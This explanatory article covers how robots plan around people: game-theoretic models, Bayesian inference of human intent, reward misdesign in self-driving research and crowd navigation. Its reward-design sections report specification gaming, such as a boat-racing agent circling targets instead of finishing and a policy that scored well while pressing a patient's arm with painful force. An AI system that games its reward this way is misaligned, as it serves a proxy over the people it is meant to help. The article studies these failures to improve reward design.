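# What Robots Should Optimise When They Work With and Around People

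## How a robot's decision problem changes when a person is in it

Human-robot interaction is the study of robots that work near people, alongside them or on their behalf. Some researchers study what a robot should look like and how it should hold a conversation. Others, closer to control theory, study how a robot should choose its physical actions when people move through the same space and the task is meant to help one of them. The robot might be a car among other drivers, an arm at a kitchen counter or a delivery robot in a corridor. These researchers start from a decision problem that has no people in it.

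### The robot on its own

Engineers describe a robot's situation at any moment by a *state*, x: where the arm is, where the dishes are, how fast everything is moving. The robot takes an *action*, u, and the state changes. A *reward function*, r(x, u), gives a number to each state and action, higher for better, and a *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual formal version, the Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, the reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. Leaving the discount aside, the robot's objective is the expected value of

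R = r(x⁰, u⁰) + r(x¹, u¹) + … + r(xᵀ, uᵀ)

where T is the last step it plans for, and the best policy is the one that makes this total as large as possible.

Suppose a robot arm clears a kitchen counter. Its designer awards 10 points for every dish that reaches the dishwasher and subtracts 1 for every second and 50 for every broken item. With those numbers and a model of how dishes move, a planner can compare ways of clearing the counter and pick the best one, so nobody has to script the motions.

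Now suppose a person reaches across the counter for a cup. Where their hand goes next depends on what they came for and what they think the arm is about to do. An engineer could leave the formula unchanged and treat the hand as one more moving object, with its motion included in the transition probabilities, but x, as described so far, includes neither the person's goal nor their expectation about the arm.

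### Two parties, two rewards

Anca Dragan, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has built much of her research around that gap. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, wrote the interaction down as a game with two players. The state now has three parts, x = (x_W, x_R, x_H), for the world, the robot and the human. Each party acts, and each has its own reward function:

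r_R(x, u_R, u_H; θ_R) for the robot

r_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ_H) for the person

Summing either party's reward over the whole interaction gives that party's total, R_R or R_H. The symbol θ stands for intent, which may be a goal (the cup rather than the plate) or the weights in a reward function, such as how much a driver cares about speed compared with distance from the next car.

The robot's reward and the person's reward each depend on both of their actions. The arm loses time if the hand blocks its way, and the person loses time if the arm gets to the cup first. Neither necessarily knows the other's θ. Dragan's later slides, *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, express the change by adding one symbol to the robot's objective. Instead of maximising the expected value of U(π_R), the robot maximises the expected value of U(π_R, π_H), where U is total reward and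 π_R and π_H are the robot's and the person's policies. This is harder because the engineer cannot choose π_H. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) still starts from the same two-player game, for cars at an intersection.

### Why the robot does not solve the whole game

A motorway merge shows what solving such a game would involve. An automated car on the slip road can go now or wait. A driver already in the lane can slow down or keep going. Take these made-up rewards, the car's first and the driver's second:

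| | Driver slows | Driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes now | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| Car waits | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

A *best response* is the action that is best for one party given the other's action. If the car goes, the driver's best response is to slow down, which gives the driver 1 instead of −10. If the car waits, the driver's best response is to keep going. A pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) uses the same definition for two vehicles, requiring that neither can improve its own return by changing only its own action. This merge has two equilibria. Either the car goes and the driver slows, or the car waits and the driver keeps going.

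Dragan gave three reasons against predicting people by assuming that they solve the game and play the solution: the computation is intractable, the game will have many equilibria if the robot's and the person's rewards differ, and people do not make everyday decisions that way.

The objection that these games take too much computation has weakened for small cases. *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025) models a human player and a robot player carrying the two ends of a long load. A numerical solver looks one second ahead, in ten equal steps, and finds an equilibrium. Both players apply its first action, and the solver runs again at the next time step. "Intractable" is therefore too strong a word for two players and a one-second horizon, though it is still fair for long horizons in which each party must also infer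 the other's hidden θ.

Faster solvers don't reduce the number of equilibria. Even a robot that computed all of them would not know which one the person was using, and a wrong guess can lead to a much worse outcome. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* measured this effect by having each simulated robot follow a different equilibrium of the same game.

The robots in that 2025 paper collided in most cases, and when they corrected course along the way, they still collided in almost every scenario. Dragan tied the problem to differing rewards, but it can also arise between two people with identical interests, as when they meet in a corridor with two equally good ways to pass.

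Several groups have responded by having the robot infer the equilibrium. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (2020) assumes that the people present have already settled on one, and the robot works out which. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, tested this approach on a close-quarters pick-and-place task. With a simulated human, their robot had fewer than half the collisions of the best alternative, and with real participants it performed about as well as a second person did. In *MultiNash-PF* (2024), a person and a wheeled robot swapped places. The robot computed one equilibrium for passing on the left and one for passing on the right, compared the person's path so far with each, and avoided a collision in all 10 trials. The test was small, and the experimenters had told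 the person to yield to one side or the other.

Dragan's remaining objection, that people do not reason this way, seems the most serious, because faster solvers and equilibrium inference both assume that the person is playing an equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) raises the same doubt, particularly about repeated games. One alternative is the level-k model, in which a level-0 player follows some simple rule, a player at each higher level best-responds to the level below, and nobody reasons all the way to equilibrium. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) prepares a set of such policies in advance and estimates during the task which one fits the person.

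Dragan's own shortcut for driving is simpler still. The person takes the robot's plan as fixed and best-responds to it, and the robot chooses its plan with that response in mind:

BR(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x⁰, u_R, u_H; θ_H)

robot's plan = the u_R that maximises R_R(x⁰, u_R, BR(u_R); θ_R)

Here u_R and u_H are whole sequences of actions. In the merge, a car that first predicts that the driver will keep going and then plans around that prediction will wait, because going would earn −10. He and colleagues call this approach "predict then plan" and object that it misses how each side reacts to the other. A car that uses the best-response formula expects the driver to slow if it goes, so it compares 3 for going with 1 for waiting, and goes.

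The shortcut assumes that the driver can see the car's plan and that the car has the driver's reward function. It also gives the car the first move, so the car always steers towards the equilibrium that gives it the highest reward. If the driver is looking at a phone, the same plan earns −10. Going has a higher expected reward than waiting, which earns 1, only if the driver slows with a probability above about 0.85, so the car needs a model that gives probabilities for what people will do.

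### Actor, observer and source of the objective

When a robot works around people, their actions affect the result. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Anca Dragan* episode, Dragan described what happens when a merging car ignores its influence on other drivers. It predicts that the traffic will keep coming, finds that every possible path crosses somebody's predicted path, and gets stuck. Dragan compared the situation to an underactuated system, a machine with some joints that its motors cannot drive directly. Similarly, the car can influence what another driver does but cannot decide it.

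People also watch the robot and infer its intent. While the arm works at the counter, the person judges whether it is heading for the cup or the plate, and reaches for the other one. A driver who sees a car cut someone off concludes that it drives aggressively and leaves it more room. The person holds a *belief* about θ_R, a probability distribution over the robot's possible intents, and each robot action is new evidence. The robot's planner therefore has to include that belief in the state. The shortest path to the plate may no longer be the best one if its first half looks just like a path to the cup.

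The robot's objective also comes from a person. Whoever wants the kitchen clean also has preferences about how the plates should go in and how close the arm may come. On the motorway, the car should serve its passenger, while the driver in the next lane has their own destination. Dragan's 2017 formulation therefore does not take even θ_R as given. A robot built to help someone should optimise what that person wants, and a hand-written reward is only a designer's often faulty attempt to express that in numbers. In the seminar talk *Optimizing for coordination with people*, Dragan concluded that every robotics task is a human-robot interaction task, because its specification lies with a human. Assistance games formalise this by having the person and robot share one reward function that only the person knows.

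### Inferring intent from actions

Predicting a person and serving them both require some estimate of θ_H. On the podcast, Dragan called the two tasks very similar because knowing what a person wants makes it easier to predict what they will do next, though she granted that not everyone agrees. To infer what a person wants from their actions, the robot needs a *human model*, an assumption about how a person acts given what they want.

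The most common one is the *Boltzmann-rational* model. The person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its reward:

P(u_H | x, θ_H) = exp(β × Q(x, u_H; θ_H)) / (the sum of the same expression over all available actions)

Q is the reward a person can expect from taking an action and then behaving sensibly. The model treats people as more likely to choose actions with higher Q, but still able to make mistakes. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) still uses this model, and scores a user's action by how much closer it brings the robot to the goal, minus a penalty for effort.

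The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) explains that every action is equally likely at β = 0, and that the person almost always picks the best one when β is large. In the merge table, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 changes the car's best action from going to waiting, because the probability that the driver slows when the car goes drops from near certainty to 0.75.

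The exponential form has some justification beyond convenience. *LESS is More* (2020) traces it to the choice axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce. Dragan's slides derive it as the most random way of behaving that falls short of the best expected reward by a given amount, and so the one that adds the fewest further assumptions. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a third justification, that the formula describes the best policy for someone who starts out indifferent and can put only limited effort into finding out which action is good.

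With the human model in hand, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The new belief in each intent is proportional to the old belief times the probability of the observed action under that intent:

b′(θ_H) ∝ b(θ_H) × P(u_H | x, θ_H)

Back at the counter, the cup stands on the left and the plate on the right. The person wants one of them, and the robot starts with even odds. Moving left is worth 2 if the goal is the cup and 0 if it is the plate, and moving right is the reverse. Let β = 1. Someone who wants the cup moves left with probability e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88, and someone who wants the plate does so with probability 0.12. The hand moves left. The belief in the cup becomes

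(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

and a second move to the left raises it to 0.98. With β = 0.5 the person makes more mistakes, each move says less about the goal, and the first one lifts the belief only to 0.73. It then takes two moves to reach 0.88. A move left followed by a move right returns the belief to even odds whatever β is.

The result also depends on which actions the designer lists. *LESS is More* points out that Luce had in mind choices among discrete, clearly different options, while a hand can reach a cup along countless nearly identical paths. Suppose the designer lists two almost equal leftward paths and one rightward path, with the same rewards for each direction as before. With β = 1, one move left now raises the robot's belief that the cup is the goal to 0.81 instead of 0.88, though the person has not changed.

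The robot isn't told the right value of β either. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) reports that earlier systems that infer what an operator wants typically set it to 1. A robot can instead estimate β along with the person's goal. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) do this for robots moving among several people in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. Their running example is a shopper in a grocery store, where the goals are the locations of items and β can be 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. The robot assigns a probability to each combination of goal and β, and a graphics processor computes new predictions 125 times a second.

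If those three values are equally likely at the start and the person at the kitchen counter moves left and then right, the robot still thinks they are as likely to want the cup as the plate, but its belief in β = 1.5 falls from 0.33 to 0.09. It has therefore learned a good deal about how far to trust its own predictions.

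## Why hand-written objectives go wrong around people

A robot that predicts people well still maximises whatever objective its designer gave it. The arm at the kitchen counter loses a point for every second it takes. Even if it knows exactly where the person's hand will go next, a plan that saves two seconds by swinging a knife close past that hand scores 2 points more, because the reward has no penalty for frightening the person. Dragan told Conn (2017), in *Anca Dragan Interview*, that even AI experts find it really hard to specify what a system should maximise, and that the usual definition of how a robot should move had left people out.

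The best-documented cases come from driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 that used reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves through repeated attempts that earn more or less reward. They tried to fully reconstruct the reward used in ten of the papers, mostly by writing to the papers' authors, because only one of the ten fully described the car's task. The errors they and later researchers found fall into four groups: leaving out an effect on people, getting the trade-offs wrong, rewarding a means instead of the outcome, and overlooking differences between people and the interests of bystanders.

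### Effects that nobody put in the reward

A robot that maximises a reward will give up any amount of something the reward omits for the smallest gain in something it includes. Knox and colleagues take this point from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper which warned that an omission "implicitly expresses indifference". In their example, a driving reward that counts progress but ignores passenger comfort encourages hard acceleration and sudden jolts. Late braking is a subtler problem because the car may stop in good time, but for a moment the passenger can't tell whether it has detected the obstacle. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, still listed nine driving papers whose rewards had no comfort term.

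*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward, sees how the trained robot behaves and revises the reward. In one task, the robot had to scratch an itch on a simulated patient's arm. A policy trained this way scored at least 75% on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on the benchmark's separate reward for the patient's preferences, but a researcher who looked only at the main score would have called the robot a success.

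### What a crash costs

A reward function can include the right things and still weigh them badly. Knox and colleagues tested this by comparing a trip in which a car drives halfway to its destination and crashes with one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions for which the team could calculate both totals scored the crash higher. In those seven, the reward for driving, or the avoided penalty for standing still, outweighed the penalty for the collision.

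The other two rewards passed this test but failed a stricter one, which asks how much risk a reward makes worth taking. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds, and suppose that every failed trip ends in a crash. The indifference point is the p at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected total G:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a designer gives a self-driving car 100 for completing a trip, 0 for staying parked and −10 for crashing. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and parking score equally when 100p − 10(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/11. Driving therefore scores at least as well as parking even if the car crashes in 10 of every 11 trips. If each trip is 10 kilometres long and each crash happens halfway, those 11 trips cover 60 kilometres, so the car crashes every 6 kilometres on average. For parking to score higher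 whenever the car crashes more than once in 100,000 trips, the designer would have to set the crash value at about −10 million.

Knox and colleagues converted the nine rewards' indifference points into kilometres per collision and compared them with figures for American drivers. Drivers aged 16 and 17 crash more often than any other age group, and the team multiplied their crash rate by 37 to estimate how often they would crash when legally drunk. Even the strictest of the nine rewards scored driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimate for drunk teenagers.

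The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But a factor of 2,000 is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were quite wrong.

One practical argument for small crash penalties is that they make learning possible. A car that has just begun to learn crashes constantly. If each crash subtracts 10 million points, the learning algorithm soon rates its current policy, correctly, as too dangerous to use, and the car stops moving. It then gathers no more experience and never learns to drive.

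Knox and colleagues reply that this confuses the task with a way of teaching it. A crash is equally bad however well the car drives, but a penalty low enough to keep a car moving while it is still learning will be too low once it is trained. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training. The reply seems right in principle, but the article includes no experiment with either method and lists such a demonstration as future work.

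Even a large collision penalty can be too crude. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that the simplest safety term subtracts the same amount for any collision, so a low-speed scrape is penalised as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some of the papers they reviewed vary the penalty with the car's speed or with who or what it hits. Knox and colleagues consider expressing everything in money instead, which would make the units match and remove the need for weights. Governments already do part of this. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death.

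### Paying for the means

Of the 19 driving papers, 13 rewarded cars for how they drove instead of for the results. The rewarded behaviours were staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles, keeping the steering wheel straight or not changing lanes. These often accompany good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes can keep a car close to an erratic pedestrian when moving over would be safer.

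Designers add such terms because the outcome that matters may come only at the end of a long trip, and a learner that rarely reaches the end gets almost no feedback. Adding rewards along the way is called *reward shaping*, but the learner maximises those rewards too. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) cites an example from OpenAI, where researchers rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game. The boat circled a group of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race.

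It is possible to give hints without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the best-known method in 1999. The designer gives every state x a number Φ(x), its potential, for instance one that rises as the car nears its destination. Leaving the discount aside, the hint for each step is

Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Over a whole trip these differences cancel, and only Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) remains. A car that drives in a circle loses exactly as much potential as it gains. If the designer also sets the potential of every final state to zero, all trips from the same starting point receive the same total in hints, so the hints don't change their ranking. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight of the papers that used shaping. None separated the hints from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee, and only two acknowledged using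 shaping.

Measuring outcomes also takes care. If progress is measured as the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway averages 0.5 per trip, and so does one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would rather use the second taxi, as most passengers presumably would. Being left halfway can be worse than never setting off, and how much worse depends on whether the passenger was going to the chemist for urgent medicine or for a snack.

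### Whose preferences count

A single right reward may not exist, though the examples so far have assumed that one does and that the designer missed it. Passengers disagree about how fast a car should go, and the car also affects cyclists, pedestrians, other drivers and the people who live along the road. Knox and colleagues list all of these as stakeholders. They add that the weight each deserves may vary with the region and the driving culture, so a manufacturer might need many reward functions, or one that takes the context as an input. None of the papers in Abouelazm and colleagues' later review adjusted its reward to the context. Even a single operator can shift the balance, as Waymo did when it changed its driving style.

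The motorway merge from the previous section shows why weights are hard to choose. Going first gave the car a reward of 3 and the other driver 1, and waiting reversed those numbers. Suppose an engineer adds w times the other driver's reward to the car's objective. Going first is now worth 3 + w and waiting is worth 1 + 3w, so the car still goes first whenever w is below 1. It gives way only if the engineer counts a stranger at least as heavily as the paying passenger, and traffic measurements can't determine what w should be.

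Bystanders' interests are also harder to measure. There is no obvious way to score a driver's courtesy in leaving a gap on a busy road, for example. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a designer can reasonably reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but would struggle to reward it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows.

### Tuning until the robot looks right

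All eight author teams who described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This probably catches the worst failures, and Knox and colleagues think it may explain why they saw no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers. Trial and error also fits the reward to the situations the designer happened to watch and the algorithm they happened to use.

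Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Their experiments used Hungry Thirsty, a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and should spend as few of them as possible hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

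The team trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents achieved the real goal. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm, such as the discount factor, and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlations between the old and new orders were only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so how well a reward worked depended on the algorithm's settings. With one reward, agents spent about seven times as much time without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 as at 0.99.

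Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to write a reward and choose an algorithm for the same task. The results were poor for a problem with four numbers:

- 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing for some positions of the food and water.
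- Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier rejected a reward that did far better with at least one standard algorithm.
- 97% added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn without it.

The most common mistake in reasoning, made by 83% of participants, was to rate how good each state is and use the ratings as rewards. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The ranking looks sensible, but the learner maximises the sum of the rewards, so its best policy is to stand at the water and drink until time runs out. An agent that does this collects 0.3 on most steps, while one that leaves to eat eventually gets thirsty and loses points at every step on the way back.

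The experiment used a single grid world with no people in it, and participants had only an hour. But they knew exactly what counted as success and could calculate it, an advantage that designers of robots for homes and roads lack.

Language models now do much of this trial and error, with mixed results. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined reward functions that two automated systems, Eureka and URDP, had written for 20 tasks with a dexterous robot hand. The robot could earn a high reward while failing the task under 10.4% of Eureka's functions and 4.7% of URDP's. Also, 21.2% of Eureka's functions and 12.6% of URDP's gave no useful signal to learn from.

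A person watching the result may also miss such failures. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the authors watched videos of trained robots and rated how fully each had completed its task. Their ratings followed the benchmark scores closely on ordinary manipulation tasks, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation was only 0.36 on assistive tasks, in which a robot touches a person. The paper's explanation is that success on assistive tasks depends on things like contact force, which a video doesn't show. This is thin evidence because there were only two raters.

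### Checks and repairs

Knox and colleagues turned their findings into eight checks, several of which need only pencil and paper.

| Check | What the designer asks | A failure is |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of acting, with no guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged? | a fault |
| Preference order | Does the reward rank two outcomes the opposite way from nearly everyone? | a fault |
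| Indifference point | Does the reward make more risk worthwhile than people would accept? | a fault |
| Loopholes | Does the trained robot keep doing something unwanted that earns reward? | a fault |
| Missing terms | Does the reward ignore a result that matters? | a warning |
| Redundant terms | Do two terms count the same result, as collision and repair costs can? | a warning |
| Trial and error | Did someone tune the reward to make a particular learner do better? | a warning |
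| Incomplete description | Does the write-up leave out part of the reward or the task settings? | a warning |

The checks find faults in a reward but do not supply a better one. Abouelazm and colleagues also object that some of the checks, such as the search for loopholes, are impractical to do by hand for a task as complex as driving. Work published in 2026 offers more constructive help.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, begin by having the designer list in plain language what the robot should achieve and keep asking why each item matters. "Drive smoothly" matters because jolts are unpleasant, so the real objective is to minimise passenger discomfort, and the designer looks for a way to measure it, such as a satisfaction score. Next, an algorithm uses a graph of which measurements influence which others to choose the cheapest set that covers every objective.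 To find the weights, a person chooses between pairs of invented trips, perhaps a quick expensive one and a slow cheap one. Each answer rules out about half of the weights still possible. With a single unknown trade-off, ten consistent answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original range.

The paper supports this with proofs and driving examples, and reports no experiment or user study. Its own example shows how easily a means can end up back in the objective. It measures collisions by peak acceleration or jerk, but an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian also produces high values of both. Abouelazm and colleagues had already warned that penalties for hard braking may conflict with safety.

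A different approach leaves the designer in charge and supplies a score. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, ask a person which of two recorded attempts is better, for many pairs, and check whether the reward gives the preferred attempt a higher total. If there are no ties, the score is

(agreements − disagreements) / (agreements + disagreements)

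A reward that matches the person on 12 of 15 pairs scores 0.6, and one that always matches scores 1. The researchers tested the score with 11 practitioners who tuned the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. One of the researchers had ranked the attempts. Six participants saw the score and five did not. Landers trained on rewards from the group that saw the score reached the pad in 63% of attempts, against 20% for the other group. The group that saw the score also reported a 30% lower workload. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was still tedious with the score, taking an average of 44 adjustments.

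The same team therefore had an algorithm adjust the weights to raise a smooth version of the score, which they call Soft-TAC. They tested it on Lunar Lander, the simulated robots Reacher and Hopper, and the racing game Gran Turismo 7. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with Soft-TAC reached the pad in 70% of attempts, compared with 50% for the usual way of learning from comparisons, though the difference could be due to chance. Agents trained on the simulator's built-in reward reached the pad in 100% of attempts.

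The racing results are more relevant to people with different preferences. When the rankings favoured aggressive driving, the algorithm learned to reward overtaking heavily and to put almost no penalty on collisions. When they favoured timid driving, it learned a large collision penalty and no reward for overtaking. It captured both styles, but the aggressive version left out the interests of the other 19 drivers because nobody had asked for their rankings. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which introduced the score, adds that it can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. The score also provides no information about situations that don't appear in any of the recorded attempts.

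*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with a ranking of objectives: safety, then risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. A lower objective decides only between actions that are equally good on the higher ones, so no amount of progress can make up for a crash. Applied strictly, this ranking would bring back the car that never moves, because parking always carries slightly less risk than driving. In terms of the indifference test, it acts like an infinite crash penalty. The method therefore treats two actions as equal on an objective when the difference between them is below a set tolerance. It measures that difference over the whole range of returns each action might bring, because averages hide rare disasters.

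They trained cars to cross junctions without traffic lights or signs in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested them on junctions the cars had not seen. Compared with a standard learner trained on a weighted sum, the ranked objectives raised the success rate in the densest traffic from 43% to 64% and cut collisions from 54% of attempts to 35%. This is a large improvement, but the driving is still very poor. The results also depended heavily on the tolerance. With a value of 0.4 instead of 0.2, success in dense traffic fell to 46%. Someone still has to choose that value, which determines how much safety the car may give up for progress, much as the weights did. The ranking also puts lane keeping, which Knox and colleagues would call a means, above progress.

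### Whether a complete objective is possible

Better methods might reduce these errors, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that no method can eliminate them. They compare a reward function to a contract. Ideally, an employer would write a contract that states what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Economists call this a complete contingent contract, and they have long held that writing one is routinely impossible. People can't foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and some facts are hard to observe or to prove to a court. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

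Reward designers face similar limits. They overlook some circumstances, decide that others aren't worth the engineering effort, and encounter some that no known technique can capture in a usable reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill in what the written terms leave out. Suppose a mover's contract pays for each box carried across a room and has no term covering a vase that later appears in the way. The mover walks around the vase, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded on the same terms goes straight through it. Telling the robot to disturb as little as possible doesn't solve the problem, because the boxes might hold medical equipment that injured people need at once, and then nobody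 would care about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need to let robots draw on such outside norms.

Their comparison also suggests that when some goals are harder to measure than others, the best reward to write down may differ from an accurate statement of what the designer values. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they spend more time on test preparation and less on things that tests don't measure well, so a fixed salary can produce better teaching. Similarly, a designer who can measure speed well but courtesy badly may make a car drive better by rewarding speed less than it is really worth.

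This argument by analogy doesn't prove that every task is impossible to specify fully. A welding robot in a locked cage may have a complete enough reward, since little can happen there that its designer hasn't planned for. Without the cage, the robot works around people who have their own goals, fragile belongings and opinions about how close it should come. Dragan advised Conn that a robot should remain uncertain about its objective and treat what people tell it as evidence of what they actually want. Inverse reward design extends this to the written reward, which the robot treats as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind.

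## Predicting a person's goal and adapting the plan to it

Even a robot with a faultless objective has to predict what the people around it will do. The simplest way is to treat each person as a moving obstacle. The robot measures a person's position and velocity, assumes they will keep walking in a straight line at the same speed, and plans a path that stays clear of them. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017), in nearly every study of robots moving among people before 2010, the robot first predicted people's movements and then planned its own, as if people's movements did not depend on the robot's.

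### Why robots freeze in crowds

This works in a quiet corridor but fails in a busy one. People may turn or speed up, so the region where someone might be widens the further ahead the robot predicts. If it widens by 30 centimetres on each side every second, it is 3 metres across after five seconds, and one person's region blocks a 3-metre corridor. With a dozen people, no path forward is clear, so the robot gets stuck, like the merging car in the first section, or makes pointless detours. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called this the *freezing robot problem*.

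Trautman and Krause argued that the problem has little to do with how accurately a robot predicts each person, though several groups tried to solve it that way. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) explains that even a robot that knew everybody's exact path would choose an evasive route if it did not expect people to cooperate. Suppose a row of people walks towards a robot 50 centimetres wide, with gaps of 40 centimetres between them. A perfect forecast of their present paths shows no way through, but that forecast is correct only while the robot stays out of the way. A human pedestrian in the robot's place would keep walking, and somebody would turn a shoulder or step aside to make room.

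### Predicting everyone together

Trautman's alternative is to predict the robot and the people jointly. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, start with a separate probability distribution over paths for each walker, including the robot, and multiply them by a term ψ that makes collisions unlikely:

p(all paths) ∝ ψ × p(robot's path) × p(person 1's path) × … × p(person n's path)

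The term ψ contains one factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

1 − α × exp(−d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model rules out close encounters. The factor is near 1 when the two are far apart and falls to 1 − α when their paths meet. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path in that combination, observes what people did, and repeats.

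A hypothetical example shows why this leads to cooperation. A robot and a person approach each other head-on. Ignoring the other, each would go straight with probability 0.5, bend slightly with probability 0.4 and swerve widely with probability 0.1. They pass safely if both bend slightly or if at least one swerves. Let ψ be 1 for safe combinations and 0 for unsafe ones. Both bending slightly then has weight 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while the robot swerving and the person going straight has weight 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Under the joint model, the robot therefore bends slightly and predicts that the person will do the same. A robot that predicted the person's movement separately would predict that they go straight, so it would have to swerve.

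Trautman and colleagues tested the idea in 488 runs over about three months in a student cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled robot had to cross 6 metres of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain at lunchtime. Nobody told the diners what to do. At first, diners hardly noticed the robot, so the team built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, an operator stopped it and the team counted the run as unsafe.

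A planner that predicted people's likely destinations but not their cooperation was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs. The joint planner, which modelled cooperation, was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs with the same knowledge of destinations and in 28% of 89 runs without it, so modelling cooperation mattered more than knowing where people were going. The planner without cooperation often failed because it crept along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise. A simpler planner that only adjusted its forward speed was always safe, but stopped advancing above 0.55 people per square metre.

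The gap between 63% and 19% overstates the difference between the planners, because the joint planner ran more often when the cafeteria was quiet. Applying its failure rate at each crowd density to the crowds the other planner met raises its overall failure rate to about 32%, so cooperation still halves the unsafe runs. Above 0.8 people per square metre, nearly shoulder to shoulder, every automated planner consistently failed. The operator also had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably changed how diners behaved.

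Later work replaced the hand-written ψ. In *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) used recordings of real pedestrians to learn how a person's speed and direction depend on their destination and the people nearby. Their model infers each pedestrian's destination from the path so far, but it needs a list of possible destinations in advance.

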